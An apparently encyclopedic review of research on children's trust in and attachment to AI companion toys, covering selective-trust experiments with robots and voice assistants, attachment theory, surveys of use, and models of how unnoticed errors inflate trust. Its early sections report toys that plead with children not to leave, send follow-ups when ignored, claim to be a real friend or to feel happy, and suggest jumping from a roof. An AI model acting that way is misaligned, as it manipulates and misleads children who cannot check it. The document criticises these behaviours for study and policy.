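# Children's trust in and attachment to AI companions that learn

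## Trust, attachment and AI companions for children

An AI companion for children is a toy, robot or chatbot that holds a conversation and that its maker presents as a friend or playmate. The toys are mostly stuffed animals and small robots with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. They send what the child says to a chatbot like ChatGPT and speak the reply in a character's voice. Some remember the child from one day to the next. Parents and researchers mainly ask whether children believe these products more than they should, and what kind of bond children form with them.

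AI companion toys popular in early 2026 included Grem, a plush alien from the company Curio, Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur, and Miko 3, a robot. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies young people and technology, covers all three in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) as examples of toys for ages 3 to 12. Age labels are a poor guide, because some toys are labelled 13+ but their advertising shows children between 3 and 8. Companions also come as apps, such as Character.AI, where users chat with fictional characters. *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year moratorium on chatbot toys in November 2026.

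### Three ways a companion can adapt

A talking doll with a recorded voice responds to every child in the same way, whereas an adaptive companion changes how it behaves towards a child as the child uses it. It can do this in three quite different ways.

The simplest way for a companion to learn is by storing facts. The software keeps notes (the child's name, a new baby brother, a fear of dogs, what they talked about on Tuesday) and feeds them into later conversations. The underlying model stays the same, so deleting the notes erases what the companion has learned about the child. A companion can also adjust difficulty or style, for example by giving easier riddles after several wrong answers, or shorter sentences to a younger child. Or the developer can train the model on what keeps children engaged. The company measures which replies lead to longer or more frequent sessions, then alters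 the model to produce more replies like them. If pleading with a child to stay lengthens sessions, the training will make the toy more likely to do it, even if nobody decided that it should.

*Child–Robot Relationship Formation* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2019), a review of studies of children with social robots, distinguished memory from adjustment well before the current toys existed. It classed tailoring to the user as a characteristic of the robot, and conversation that draws on shared memories as a style of interaction, because relationships take time and a common past. It did not include training on engagement in either category.

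There is good evidence that AI toys now on sale have memory, but much less that they are trained on engagement. Common Sense Media found toys that refer back to earlier conversations, use the child's name often and build stories around the child's interests, though they also sometimes lose track of what the child has just said. In the same assessment, it reports that toys collect data on what makes a child engage or disengage, and that some companies share children's data for training AI models. When a tester using an account for a six-year-old ignored Bondu, the toy sent several follow-up messages. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) describes Senator Marsha Blackburn bringing a Miko to a Senate hearing and objecting to lines such as "please don't go!" Neither example shows training on engagement, because a programmer could have written the follow-up rule by hand and a scriptwriter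 could have written the line. The data needed for such training exist, but it is still unclear whether any toy company uses them that way.

Parents can, in principle, read and erase stored facts about their child, but they have no way to inspect or undo behavior that a model learned from thousands of other children's conversations.

### Trust and calibration

van Straten and colleagues define trust as the expectation that someone will keep their word, together with reliance on that person's knowledge and intent. Knowledge and intent can come apart. A child may have a grandfather who is hopeless on the planets and whose kindness she never doubts, and a know-it-all classmate of whom the reverse is true. Psychologists have mostly tested trust in knowledge, with experiments on selective trust, in which a child hears from two informants with different records of accuracy and chooses whom to believe.

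AI companions invite both kinds of trust. They answer factual questions, often with great confidence. Bondu, for example, wrongly told a tester that iron, rather than neon, is the most abundant element in the Milky Way with a two-digit atomic number. They also profess affection. When a tester raised a worry about using the toy too much, Bondu insisted that it was "real as your friend". A child can eventually check the claim about iron in a book, but has no similar way to test the claim about friendship. Common Sense Media points out that some of the companies behind these companions limit free use to 30 hours a month and charge for more.

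Trust in what a source says is easier to quantify. Trust calibration is the match between how much a child relies on a source and how reliable that source is for the task. Suppose a toy answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and the child accepts 95 of the answers. The child's reliance is 95% and the toy's reliability is 80%, so the child overtrusts it by 15 percentage points. At least 15 of the accepted answers must be wrong, because only 80 were right. If the child accepts answers regardless of whether they are true, the child will accept 19 of the 20 wrong answers (95%) on average.

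A gap of zero does not guarantee good judgement. A child who accepts 80 of the 100 answers at random is perfectly calibrated by this measure, yet on average accepts 16 false answers and rejects 16 true ones. An overall figure can also hide differences between topics. If two thirds of the questions are about animals, where the toy is right 95% of the time, and the rest are about health, where it is right half the time, its overall accuracy is still 80%. A child who accepts 95% of the answers on both topics is well calibrated on animals but overtrusts the toy by 45 points on health, where overtrust matters more.

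Real error rates for AI companions are hard to find. Common Sense Media rated 27% of the toys' outputs as inappropriate for children, but this figure doesn't measure how often the toys were wrong, because the testers raised sensitive subjects on purpose and an inappropriate answer can be accurate. Bondu, for example, correctly explained the cannabis slang "420" on an account for a six-year-old. Advice can also be bad without being false. When asked for more places to jump from, Miko 3 suggested a roof or a window and added a reminder to be safe.

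In a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, reported in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), only 35% knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones, and only 10% were sure of it. Children who believe AI can make this distinction may trust it too much, though they might still doubt a particular answer.

### Attachment, closeness and calling a toy a friend

In ordinary speech a child is "attached" to anything she would hate to lose. Developmental psychologists mean something narrower. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory in the mid-twentieth century to explain the tie between young children and the people who look after them, and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth worked out how to observe it. In her Strange Situation procedure, a parent leaves a one-year-old in an unfamiliar room for a few minutes and then returns, while observers record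 what the infant does. Four things mark out an attachment figure:

- The child seeks closeness to this particular person, above all when tired, ill or afraid.
- The person is a safe haven: a hurt or frightened child goes to them for comfort and calms down.
- The person is a secure base, whose presence makes the child willing to explore and try new things.
- The child shows distress at separation, and a substitute does not easily put it right.

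Hugging a toy does not establish that it meets any of these criteria, because children also hug toys when they are happy, when an adult is watching, or because the toy is soft. For a toy to count as a safe haven, the child would have to reach for it after a nightmare, in preference to other toys and perhaps to a parent. Calling a toy a "friend" is even weaker evidence, since young children will use the word for someone they met an hour ago in a playground. A blanket that a toddler demands every night and sobs for when it is in the wash comes closer to meeting the criteria than many toys that a child calls a best friend.

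*What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes a case that shows how hard attachment is to judge from the outside. Two children, aged 5 and 6, named an AI stuffed toy Gremmy, tied a bow round its ear, put it to bed among the other stuffed animals and came back to it all day. Days later, one of them mentioned something Gremmy had taught her. When the battery ran down, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, and he went off to search the house. The children trusted the toy's facts and instructions, and were obviously fond of it. But they were looking after the toy, whereas in attachment the child is the one who needs protecting. The account doesn't describe a frightened child going to Gremmy and calming down.

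Common Sense Media uses the word "attachment" more freely. Its assessment concludes that the toys create "real attachment" in children by remembering conversations, expressing concern and always being available. However, the testers were researchers using accounts with children's ages on them, so they documented in detail the features that might encourage a bond but could not observe a child forming one. The assessment's warning signs for parents do include one of the four criteria for attachment, distress when the child is separated from the toy.

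Most studies of children and robots measure closeness, which is weaker than attachment. Van Straten and colleagues define closeness as a feeling of connectedness or intimacy that could grow into a friendship. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. A high score means that the child likes the robot and feels connected to it, but does not necessarily mean that the child would go to it for comfort when frightened, for example during a thunderstorm.

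A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a character or figure that does not know or care about the person, such as a four-year-old's devotion to a cartoon dog. Shah and Murphy-Reuter argue that AI toys depart from this pattern because they respond to, remember, praise and comfort the individual child. The conversation does go both ways, but it is less clear that the relationship does, since, as they also say, an AI has no needs of its own and no feelings to hurt. A companion with a memory holds facts about the child, unlike a cartoon dog, but it still has nothing at stake in the friendship.

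Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Adults do it to cars and printers without being fooled, and children do it constantly in play. The worry with AI toys is that children may come to believe what they would otherwise only pretend. Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, told Klein that toys which talk and move may seem more alive than a teddy bear and that young children may not understand that they are not sentient. The toys can also encourage this belief by claiming to have feelings, as when Miko 3 told a tester that their chats made it happy. Anthropomorphism also contributes to a child's trust in a toy's goodwill, because she has to believe the toy has intentions before she can believe that they are kind.

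### How many children use them

The best figures on AI toys come from *AI in the Toy Box* (Robb and Mann, 2026), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,004 US parents of children aged 0 to 8, conducted in December 2025. Nearly half (49%) had bought an AI toy or were considering one. Ownership was 19% among parents of 5- to 8-year-olds and 12% among parents of younger children. The question excluded general voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. More than half (56%) did not want such a toy to be a companion for their child, while 19% were at least somewhat in favour. Among parents whose child already used an AI toy every day, 48% had some interest in companionship. Seeing the toy in use may win parents over, or parents who already like the idea may be more likely to buy one.

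British figures look far higher. The UK's national standards body found that someone had bought an AI toy or learning device for half of children up to 16 (BSI, 2026). That definition covers much more than talking toys, and the age range is twice as wide.

*Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) presents Common Sense Media's October 2026 survey of 1,211 young people aged 9 to 17, which Chatterjee (2026) covered for NPR in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*. Nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds, and 36% of 9-year-olds, had used an AI chatbot or companion. Among 9- to 12-year-olds, 26% used AI every week, and only 15% of users said they enjoyed it "a lot". In March 2026, Common Sense Media had reported chatbot use in this age group at 58%. The March survey included schoolwork, while the October figures concern free time,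 which may explain some of the difference.

Neither survey distinguishes between using a chatbot as a friend and using it for homework help. In March, 29% of the 9- to 12-year-olds who used AI had talked to it about feelings or personal problems, which is closer to companionship than to homework help. Yet among everyone aged 9 to 17, only 5% said they would take such problems to a chatbot before a person. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion. As Robb presented it, the survey's definition excluded homework tools and assistants that just answer questions. The number of younger children who have a chatbot as a friend is unknown.

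### How little research there is on these relationships

The Digital Wellness Lab, a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, reviewed more than 30 policy and advocacy documents on AI and children for *AI in Early Childhood*. It found that 65.79% of the coverage dealt with ethical deployment (privacy, bias, safety), 19.3% with child development, 9.65% with AI literacy and 5.26% with relationships and attachment. The percentages match 114 coded items split 75, 22, 11 and 6. The last figure is the one people quote most often, but it needs some care because it probably represents about six passages.

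Shah and Murphy-Reuter, the latter of whom works at the Lab, describe the 5.26% as a share of "current published research", but it is a share of what organisations write about in policy papers. It shows that product designers looking for guidance on children's bonds with AI will find very little, but it does not measure how many studies exist.

Van Straten and colleagues found 86 studies of children and robots from 2004 to 2017 that dealt with closeness, trust or the states of mind that might lead to them. Most were small, with a median of 27 children, and 60 looked at a single point in time, which is a poor way to study a relationship. In many experiments a hidden operator controls the robot, so the children are partly responding to a person. Researchers have only just begun to directly observe young children with generative AI toys, as in a University of Cambridge study of a toy called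 Gabbo.

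## Experiments with robots that make visible mistakes

Researchers know more about how children choose between two sources of information than about how they get on with AI toys. Most of this knowledge comes from one kind of experiment. Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) carried it out with three- and four-year-olds in *Trust in Testimony*, and other psychologists later replaced the people with robots and voice assistants. The mistakes in these experiments are obvious, such as calling an apple a house, so the child knows the speaker is wrong.

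### How the standard experiment works

The experiment has three steps. The examples here come from *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009), in which the informants were preschool teachers.

1. Two informants name things the child already knows. One gets every name right. The other gets every name wrong, and calls a brush a plate.
2. The experimenter shows the child something she has no name for, such as a sprinkler head, and asks which of the two informants she would like to ask about it.
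3. The informants give different made-up names. One says it is a "doap" and the other says it is a "thaf", and the child says which she thinks is right.

The child cannot check the name a speaker gives a new object, so she can only judge it by what she knows of the speakers. If children ignored who had been right before, they would side with the accurate speaker about half the time. Koenig and colleagues found that the children who could say which speaker had been right or wrong then believed the accurate one about the new objects.

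Corriveau and Harris describe an experiment from 2005 in which four-year-olds preferred the accurate speaker but three-year-olds did not. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) then made the task easier to follow by keeping each speaker in the same place, repeating what each had said, and showing four mistakes instead of three. With these changes the three-year-olds preferred the accurate speaker too, though less strongly than the four-year-olds. The three-year-olds in the earlier experiment may therefore have failed partly because they lost track of who said what. In *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant 1 week after exposure* (2009), Corriveau and Harris found that three- and four-year-olds still preferred the accurate speaker a week later.

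Older preschoolers will even reconsider what a speaker told them before they knew she made mistakes. In *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020) reversed the order of the steps for 42 five-year-olds. Two women on a screen each pointed to a different strange object and called it the "Mido". The children then heard one of the women call a baby a car and a bicycle a shoe. When the experimenter asked which object was the Mido, 29 children chose the reliable woman's object, eight chose the other, and five chose both or neither. Sixteen of the 29 explained their choice by how well the women had named things. The result counts against the theory that children merely pay closer attention to a speaker who makes sense, because these children had heard both claims before either woman made a mistake.

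### Robots and voice assistants as informants

Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman, psychologists at the University of Michigan, ran two studies in which three-year-olds chose between two machines. *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes both. In one, 60 children watched videos of a purple and an orange Nao, a humanoid robot about 58 cm tall that appears in most of this research. A woman sat between the robots and asked them to name things like a hairbrush and a teddy bear. One robot was always right and the other always wrong. The children preferred to learn new words from the accurate robot, and those who thought the robots could think and decide for themselves preferred it more strongly.

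In the other study, 47 three-year-olds saw two blobs, a bit like plastic sea urchins, that spoke in the same robotic voice when a hand pulled a string. The children could tell which machine had been right, but they did not consistently believe that machine about the new objects. Brink and Wellman (2018), in *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, attribute the difference to psychological agency, meaning the apparent ability to think and choose. That may be right, but the blobs also differed from the robots in that they had no faces, did not interact with anyone, and spoke only when someone pulled the string.

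In *People Do Not Always Know Best* (2023), Baumann and colleagues showed Canadian three- and five-year-olds a Nao robot that named familiar objects correctly and a woman who named them incorrectly. The three-year-olds then accepted new names from the robot and the woman equally often, while the five-year-olds learned significantly more from the robot.

*Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study by Rebecca Stower, Arvid Kappas and Kristyn Sommer of 111 children aged three to six. Each child watched one of three pairs: a reliable robot with an unreliable human, a reliable human with an unreliable robot, or a robot and a human who were both reliable. Children generally sided with whichever had been reliable, and when both had been, they chose the robot more often. They also tended to pick the robot as the one to tell a secret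 to or have as a friend, particularly when it had been right and the human wrong.

Children were more lenient towards an unreliable human than an unreliable robot in studies that showed each child only one of them. In Li and Yow's *Do children really have a trust bias?*, 120 children aged three and a half to five and a half watched either a Nao robot or a human. They rejected new words from a robot that had made mistakes but not from a human who had. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* describes the same researchers' published study of preschoolers in Singapore, which found this leniency only in the younger children. Those below the median age of about four years and seven months accepted more from an unreliable human than from an unreliable robot, while older children distrusted both.

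The most recent experiment of this kind, *Living in a digital ecology* (Geng, Zeng and Huang, 2025), added voice assistants. It assigned each of 180 Chinese preschoolers, aged just over four on average, to one of six informants: an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or human. The children trusted the accurate voice assistants and robots and distrusted the inaccurate ones, but they trusted both the accurate and the inaccurate human. These children were therefore more likely to overtrust people than machines, at least when the machine's mistakes were obvious.

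### Why the results disagree

The number of informants explains much of the conflict. A child who hears two informants has to choose between them, but a child who hears one only has to decide whether to accept a word, and young children start out inclined to accept. In an experiment from *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (Jaswal and colleagues, 2010), an experimenter misled three-year-olds about where she had hidden a sticker. Some heard her name the wrong place, and others saw her mark it with an arrow. All looked in the wrong place at first. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the other place, while those who heard her kept believing her. If this bias is stronger for a person's voice than for a machine's, it would explain why Geng and colleagues, and Li and Yow, found that young children forgave inaccurate people but not inaccurate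 robots.

The same bias may explain why Baumann's three-year-olds split evenly. They could have ignored the mistakes, or a preference for the human could have cancelled out a preference for the accurate speaker. The second explanation looks more likely, because Brink and Wellman's three-year-olds did use accuracy when both informants were robots. A follow-up from the Canadian group, *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), also supports this explanation. It used informants that did not speak and robots with few signs of a mind. Three-year-olds noticed who was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human, while five-year-olds sided with the robot.

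Age also explains part of the pattern. Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013), writing about human informants, proposed that over the preschool years children rely more on a speaker's past reliability and less on who the speaker is. The results from Canada and Singapore fit this well, because children of three or four overlook many mistakes when the speaker is human, but by five they mostly don't.

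Stower's results are harder to reconcile with the others, because the younger children preferred the robot more strongly and the older ones leaned more towards the human. Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), in *Shall I Trust You?*, found a trend in the other direction when 94 Italian children played a guessing game with either a human or a Nao: three-year-olds tended to trust the human more and seven-year-olds the robot. Neither finding is very secure. Di Dio's trend at age three comes from only 22 children, split between the robot and the human. In Stower's study, the preference for the robot was clearest when both informants were right, so it may have more to do with which one the children found exciting. Dolan lists this novelty effect among the study's limitations.

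The evidence on agency is mixed. Brink and Wellman's results suggest that three-year-olds learn from a machine only if it shows signs of a mind, yet Geng's preschoolers tracked the accuracy of voice assistants, which have no face or limbs. Unlike a blob on a string, however, a voice assistant answers when someone speaks to it. Geng and colleagues also found that beliefs about agency helped explain differences in how much children trusted voice assistants and humans. But Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, found no such link for robots among four- to seven-year-olds. In their study, trust was associated with the belief that the robot knew the answers to a lot of questions.

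Part of the trouble may be that "having a mind" covers several different things. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, separated them in three studies with 287 children aged six to nine. They showed the children Nao robots that differed only in colour and described one as able to work things out, remember and make choices, another as able to feel happy, sad or loving and to know nice from mean, and a third as able to feel hungry, tired or in pain. In the first study, children rated the robot with emotions as the nicest, at 2.55 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 2.32 for the thinking robot. But when they had to choose which robot to trust on facts, children favoured the thinking robot over the one with emotions. They had no such preference on a social question.

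Children this age seem able to distinguish trust in a robot's knowledge from trust in its goodwill. Telling them that a robot has feelings makes it seem nicer but not better informed. However, the differences in how children rated the robots only emerged between ages seven and eight, so a five-year-old whose toy says it loves them might not separate its kindness from its knowledge as well.

Most of these experiments (Brink and Wellman, Baumann, Stower and Flanagan) also showed children the informants on video. Stower's participants watched at home with a parent running the session. Video makes the comparison fairer because neither the robot nor the human can respond to the child, but it also makes the robot a poor stand-in for a toy whose main appeal is that it responds. In Di Dio's study, the children sat at a table with their partner, and the researchers found no substantial difference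 overall between trust in the robot and trust in the human, even though the children thought the robot had much less of a mind.

### How children lose trust, and what an apology changes

In the standard experiment, the child learns an informant's record all at once and then makes a choice. A companion at home is more likely to seem reliable for a while and then get something wrong. Flanagan and colleagues built this sequence into a word-guessing game that 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults played online.

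On each of eight rounds, the player saw an unfamiliar object and three possible names for it. The partner, a Nao for some players and a young woman for others, guessed first. The player could then agree or pick one of the other two names, and a bell or buzzer showed whether the choice was right. The partner was right for four rounds and wrong for four. After each mistake it reacted in one of three ways, depending on the group:

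- "Oops, I made a mistake."
- The same words, followed by "I am so sorry."
- "Ha ha, I told you the wrong one."

The children initially trusted both partners. In the first round, when they knew nothing about the partner's vocabulary, 62% followed the robot and 61% followed the human, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Trust rose after two correct answers and stayed high until the mistakes began. After one mistake, between 57% and 68% of children still followed the partner, depending on the group. After two mistakes, between 25% and 43% did, except in the group whose human partner had boasted of misleading them, where 7% did.

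About two obvious errors undid the effect of four correct answers. After two mistakes, the children were less likely to follow a partner who had misled them on purpose than one who had erred by accident. Adults were slower to give up on the deliberate misleaders, and only the children rejected the misleaders' help outright.

Six- and seven-year-olds trusted their partners less than four- and five-year-olds or adults did. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that school has made children of this age more alert to who is right and who is wrong. The younger children may just have been playing. The six- and seven-year-olds judged a robot particularly harshly when it admitted a mistake without apologising.

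An apology helped the robot with these older children, but not the human. The odds that six- and seven-year-olds would go along with an apologetic robot were about 3.3 times the odds for an apologetic human, though the true difference could be slight or very large (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 10.2). The estimate also comes from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, and 98% of the children had a caregiver with a college degree. Flanagan and colleagues think the older children may have heard the human's apology as mere politeness but taken the robot's as sincere, because they didn't expect a machine to know the rules of politeness.

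The apology gave children no information about whether the robot's next answer would be right. The robot was wrong in every remaining round, and either of the names it had not suggested would have won the point. A child who kept following it because it had apologised was overtrusting it. Flanagan and colleagues present apologies partly as a way to stop learners from abandoning a useful device over an occasional glitch, which makes sense if the device is usually right. But a toy maker can easily add apologies to a device that is usually wrong, and they work just as well there.

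A better reason to trust a source again is that it has started getting things right. Di Dio and colleagues tested this with a doll hidden under one of two boxes. The child's partner, a human or a robot, guessed first in every round. It guessed correctly until the child had copied it three times in a row, then wrongly until the child had gone against it three times in a row, then correctly again. Each phase lasted at most ten rounds, and the researchers counted how many rounds a child took to change. Children treated the human and the robot much alike, consistent with the lack of any overall difference in trust.

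How readily children regained trust depended partly on their mental flexibility. Three-year-olds who were better at switching between rules in a separate test more readily trusted the human again, and seven-year-olds who were better at it did the same with the robot. Some of what looks like lost trust in young children may therefore be difficulty in changing their response.

In both games, children found out within seconds that their partner was wrong, because the buzzer sounded or the box was empty. The experiments measure how children respond to mistakes they know about, so they provide little evidence about how children respond to a chatbot's answers, where errors are often hard for a child to notice.

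### Whether a bond can outweigh accuracy

The robots and people in these experiments were strangers to the child, unlike a companion the child has had for six months. No experiment described so far shows whether familiarity or affection would lead a child to overlook a machine's mistakes, but two studies with human informants address a similar question.

Corriveau and Harris tested 61 children aged three to five with a teacher from their own preschool or kindergarten class and a teacher they didn't know. Each teacher was familiar to about half the children and a stranger to the rest, so the researchers could rule out that one was just more likeable. When first asked about new objects, children of every age preferred their own teacher's answers. They then saw one teacher name four everyday objects correctly and the other get all four wrong, and were asked about more new objects. The table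 gives the percentage of answers about new objects on which children sided with their own teacher.

| Age | Own teacher accurate: before | Own teacher accurate: after | Own teacher inaccurate: before | Own teacher inaccurate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 61% | 66% | 57% |
| 4 | 63% | 93% | 68% | 52% |
| 5 | 71% | 88% | 79% | 15% |

Three-year-olds hardly changed their minds, whether their teacher had been right or wrong. Four-year-olds trusted her much more if she had been right, but the drop when she had been wrong was too small to be statistically reliable. Five-year-olds almost completely stopped trusting her when she had been wrong. Each percentage is based on only ten or eleven children, though the five-year-olds' shift is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

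Every three-year-old in the study correctly named all four everyday objects, even straight after hearing their own teacher misname them. They kept trusting the teacher only about things they could not check for themselves, which is where a child would most need to know that a source is unreliable.

Familiarity also affected what the children remembered. Corriveau and Harris asked them to judge how good each teacher had been at answering, once right after the mistakes and again after the last set of new objects. When the familiar teacher had made the mistakes, three-year-olds' judgements were 67% correct the first time and 27% the second. Within a few minutes, many of them were judging their own teacher to have been more accurate than she was. Four-year-olds fell from 75% to 54%, while five-year-olds stayed at 90% or above. Children also seemed more willing to excuse a familiar teacher's mistakes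 as "just pretending", but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

These results show the effect of familiarity, which is not the same as affection. The researchers asked the teachers of the three- and four-year-olds to rate how close they were to each child, and the ratings did not predict whom the child believed. This is only weak evidence that closeness doesn't matter, because the teachers reported fairly close relationships with nearly all the children, which left little variation to compare.

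Attachment varies more between children, and a study published in the same year looked at it directly. Corriveau, Harris and colleagues, in *Young children's trust in their mother's claims*, followed 147 British children who had gone through the Strange Situation at 15 months. That procedure had sorted them into four groups:

- 96 were secure, and used their mother as a base for exploring.
- 26 were avoidant, and tended to keep away from her and explore alone.
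- Nine were resistant, and stayed close to her and watched her anxiously at the expense of exploring.
- 16 were disorganised, and behaved in confused ways around her, such as freezing.

At ages four and five, the children heard their mother and a stranger disagree about what things were. Some were new objects, and others were pictures of animals that were half one creature and half another, such as a cow and a horse. In these cases, appearance favoured neither answer. Other pictures showed unequal mixes, such as three quarters bird and one quarter fish, which the stranger called a bird and the mother called a fish.

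Secure children believed their mother when they had no other evidence, and believed the stranger when the picture clearly supported the stranger's answer. Avoidant children showed no preference for their mother even when the evidence was balanced, and rejected her claim when the animal looked mostly like the one the stranger named. Resistant children believed her when the evidence was balanced, but did not reliably choose the stranger's answer even when the animal was mostly bird. Disorganised children showed a weak preference for their mother on the new objects and none on the pictures. Differences in vocabulary or social class did not explain the pattern.

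A child can be strongly attached to someone without believing everything that person says. The securely attached children relied on their mother when she was the best source available and on what they could see when she wasn't. The anxiously attached children came closest to letting the bond outweigh the evidence, but there were only nine of them. Corriveau and colleagues urge caution about that group, and about inferring cause and effect, since secure and insecure children may also differ in temperament and self-confidence.

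Neither study involved a machine, so applying their findings to AI companions is an inference. That inference is stronger for familiarity than for attachment. A toy that a three-year-old talks to every day becomes familiar in much the way a teacher does, and the child might well keep believing it after mistakes that would make her distrust an unfamiliar robot. The attachment findings are harder to apply because the 15-month-olds in the Strange Situation had a bond with someone who had fed and comforted them since birth. Di Dio and colleagues studied children who played with an unfamiliar robot, but measured the children's attachment to people. They found that the role of this attachment in trust varied with the child's age and with whether the play partner was a human or a robot.

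It is also reasonable for children to keep trusting a preschool teacher who calls a brush a plate on film, because she has given them months of correct names. A chatbot toy may have been familiar for just as long but wrong the whole time, in which case children would not have the same reason to trust it.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could leave a robot with each child for some weeks, then introduce a second that differs only in colour and have one of the two start naming things wrongly. They would need to track how the child felt about the first robot throughout, since children's relationships with robots change over weeks. If three-year-olds kept trusting their own robot when it made mistakes and five-year-olds switched to the other, familiarity would affect children's trust in robots as it does their trust in teachers.

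## How children judge chatbot answers they cannot easily check

A chatbot's mistakes are harder for a child to catch than a robot calling a ball a shoe. They usually come in smooth, confident sentences, and they often concern things the child asked about because she didn't know them. Suppose a seven-year-old asks her toy how many hearts an octopus has, and it answers "two". The correct answer is three, but "two" sounds just as plausible to her, so she doesn't notice the mistake and has no reason to trust the toy less.

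### What children go by when they don't know the truth

Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) point out in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* that judging informants by their past accuracy requires both a track record and independent knowledge of the truth. A child who has talked to a companion for months has heard plenty of answers, but she never learns whether many of them were true.

Bernard and colleagues tested how children judge claims they cannot easily check. In videos, a rabbit and a cow told 225 children aged 4 to 11, in and around Paris, about made-up words. One animal said things like "a dibleur is a dibleur", which has to be true but tells the child nothing. The other said that a dibleur is a bird, which might be false. Children as young as four preferred to ask and believe the informative animal. They switched to the uninformative one only when the informative animal's claims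 were obviously wrong. Children in a second study, which had 159 participants, also assumed that a speaker who gave more information knew more.

This is a reasonable rule for dealing with people, who tend to have little to say about subjects they don't understand. A chatbot can produce detail on any subject, so the same rule would favour its answers whether or not the detail is right. Detail also adds ways to be wrong. If dibleurs are birds with black beaks, "a dibleur is a bird" is true, but "a dibleur is a bird with a yellow beak" is false. If they are reptiles, both claims are false.

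Children also struggle to recognise AI-generated content by its style. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) showed 37 children aged 6 to 10 a series of short texts and pictures and asked whether each came from a teacher called Ms. Shelby or from a "SmartBot". The children were right 49% of the time, about what guessing would produce, compared with 59% for a group of 49 adults. On the texts, short factual passages on subjects like animals and outer space, the children scored 47%. They leaned towards answering "human" even though the researchers had told them that exactly half the items came from the SmartBot.

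Children who used more technology at home did worse (a correlation of −0.52), though the study can't show why. When children explained their choices, they mentioned how real something looked or sounded 72 times, but whether the content was plausible only 24 times.

Langer and colleagues tested whether children could tell who had made something, not whether they believed it. AI-written text can be accurate, and only 22% of the children thought the SmartBot always gave correct information. A child talking to a robot also usually knows it is a machine. The result mainly shows that children can't rely on machine-written text sounding odd to recognize it.

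### An illustration: how unnoticed errors inflate trust

Suppose a companion gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong, and a child notices five of the errors. She takes the other 95 answers to be correct, so the companion seems 95% accurate to her when it is 80% accurate. If she relies on it as though it were 95% accurate, she overtrusts it by 15 percentage points.

In general, if *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *d* is the share of those errors that the child notices, then:

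- true accuracy = 1 − *e*
- accuracy the child experiences = 1 − *e* × *d*
- gap between them = *e* × (1 − *d*)

The gap shrinks steadily as the child notices more of the errors:

| Share of errors noticed | Errors caught in 100 answers | Accuracy experienced | True accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| 25% | 5 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| 50% | 10 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
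| 75% | 15 | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| 100% | 20 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

Using the companion more doesn't correct the mistake. After 20 answers, the child will have caught one error on average. From that alone, a statistician would put the companion's accuracy between 75% and nearly 100% (a 95% confidence interval), which still includes the true figure. After 100 answers and five noticed errors, the range is 89% to 98%. After 1,000 answers and 50 noticed errors, it is about 93% to 96%. Anyone who learns from experience faces the same problem, even without calculating intervals. The estimate becomes more precise but stays too high, because every new batch of answers has the same share of unnoticed errors.

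The problem comes from counting unchecked answers as correct. If the child checked a random quarter of the answers and judged the companion only on those, she would find 20 right and five wrong, which gives the true figure of 80%. In practice she can check only answers on subjects she already knows, and the companion may be more or less accurate on other subjects. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) describes the same difficulty in older learners, who caught obvious errors in familiar subjects but missed subtle ones in complex or unfamiliar ones.

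It is unknown how many of a companion's errors children notice at home. *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, an ongoing University of Michigan student project from the UROP Symposium, found that among children aged 7 to 14, the older ones were better at spotting mistakes. But these were grammar mistakes, which a child can notice without knowing anything about the subject.

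### Whom children say they would ask

Several studies have measured which source children would choose, but not what they do with its answers. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), children aged four to six chose between the voice assistant they knew best (Alexa, Siri or Google) and a person, who was another child for 143 of them and a teacher for the other 167.

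The experimenter asked the children whether they would ask the voice assistant or the person about things such as why it rains. She then read out an explanation from each and asked which one they liked. One gave a reason (clouds fill with water and get too heavy), and the other was circular (it rains because water falls from the sky). The voice assistant always gave the real explanations for half the children, and the person always gave them for the other half.

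Most children preferred the voice assistant to both the other child and the teacher. One child, explaining which source was better, said "She's more smarter than five billion teachers." Children tended to rate the assistant's explanations as good even when they were circular, but were evenly split on whether a teacher's circular explanations were good. A circular explanation is almost as uninformative as "a dibleur is a dibleur", so children seem to judge a person more harshly than a machine for giving an uninformative answer. The quality of the assistant's explanations still mattered somewhat, because in the teacher experiment the children who mostly sided with the assistant were more likely to do so when it gave the real explanations.

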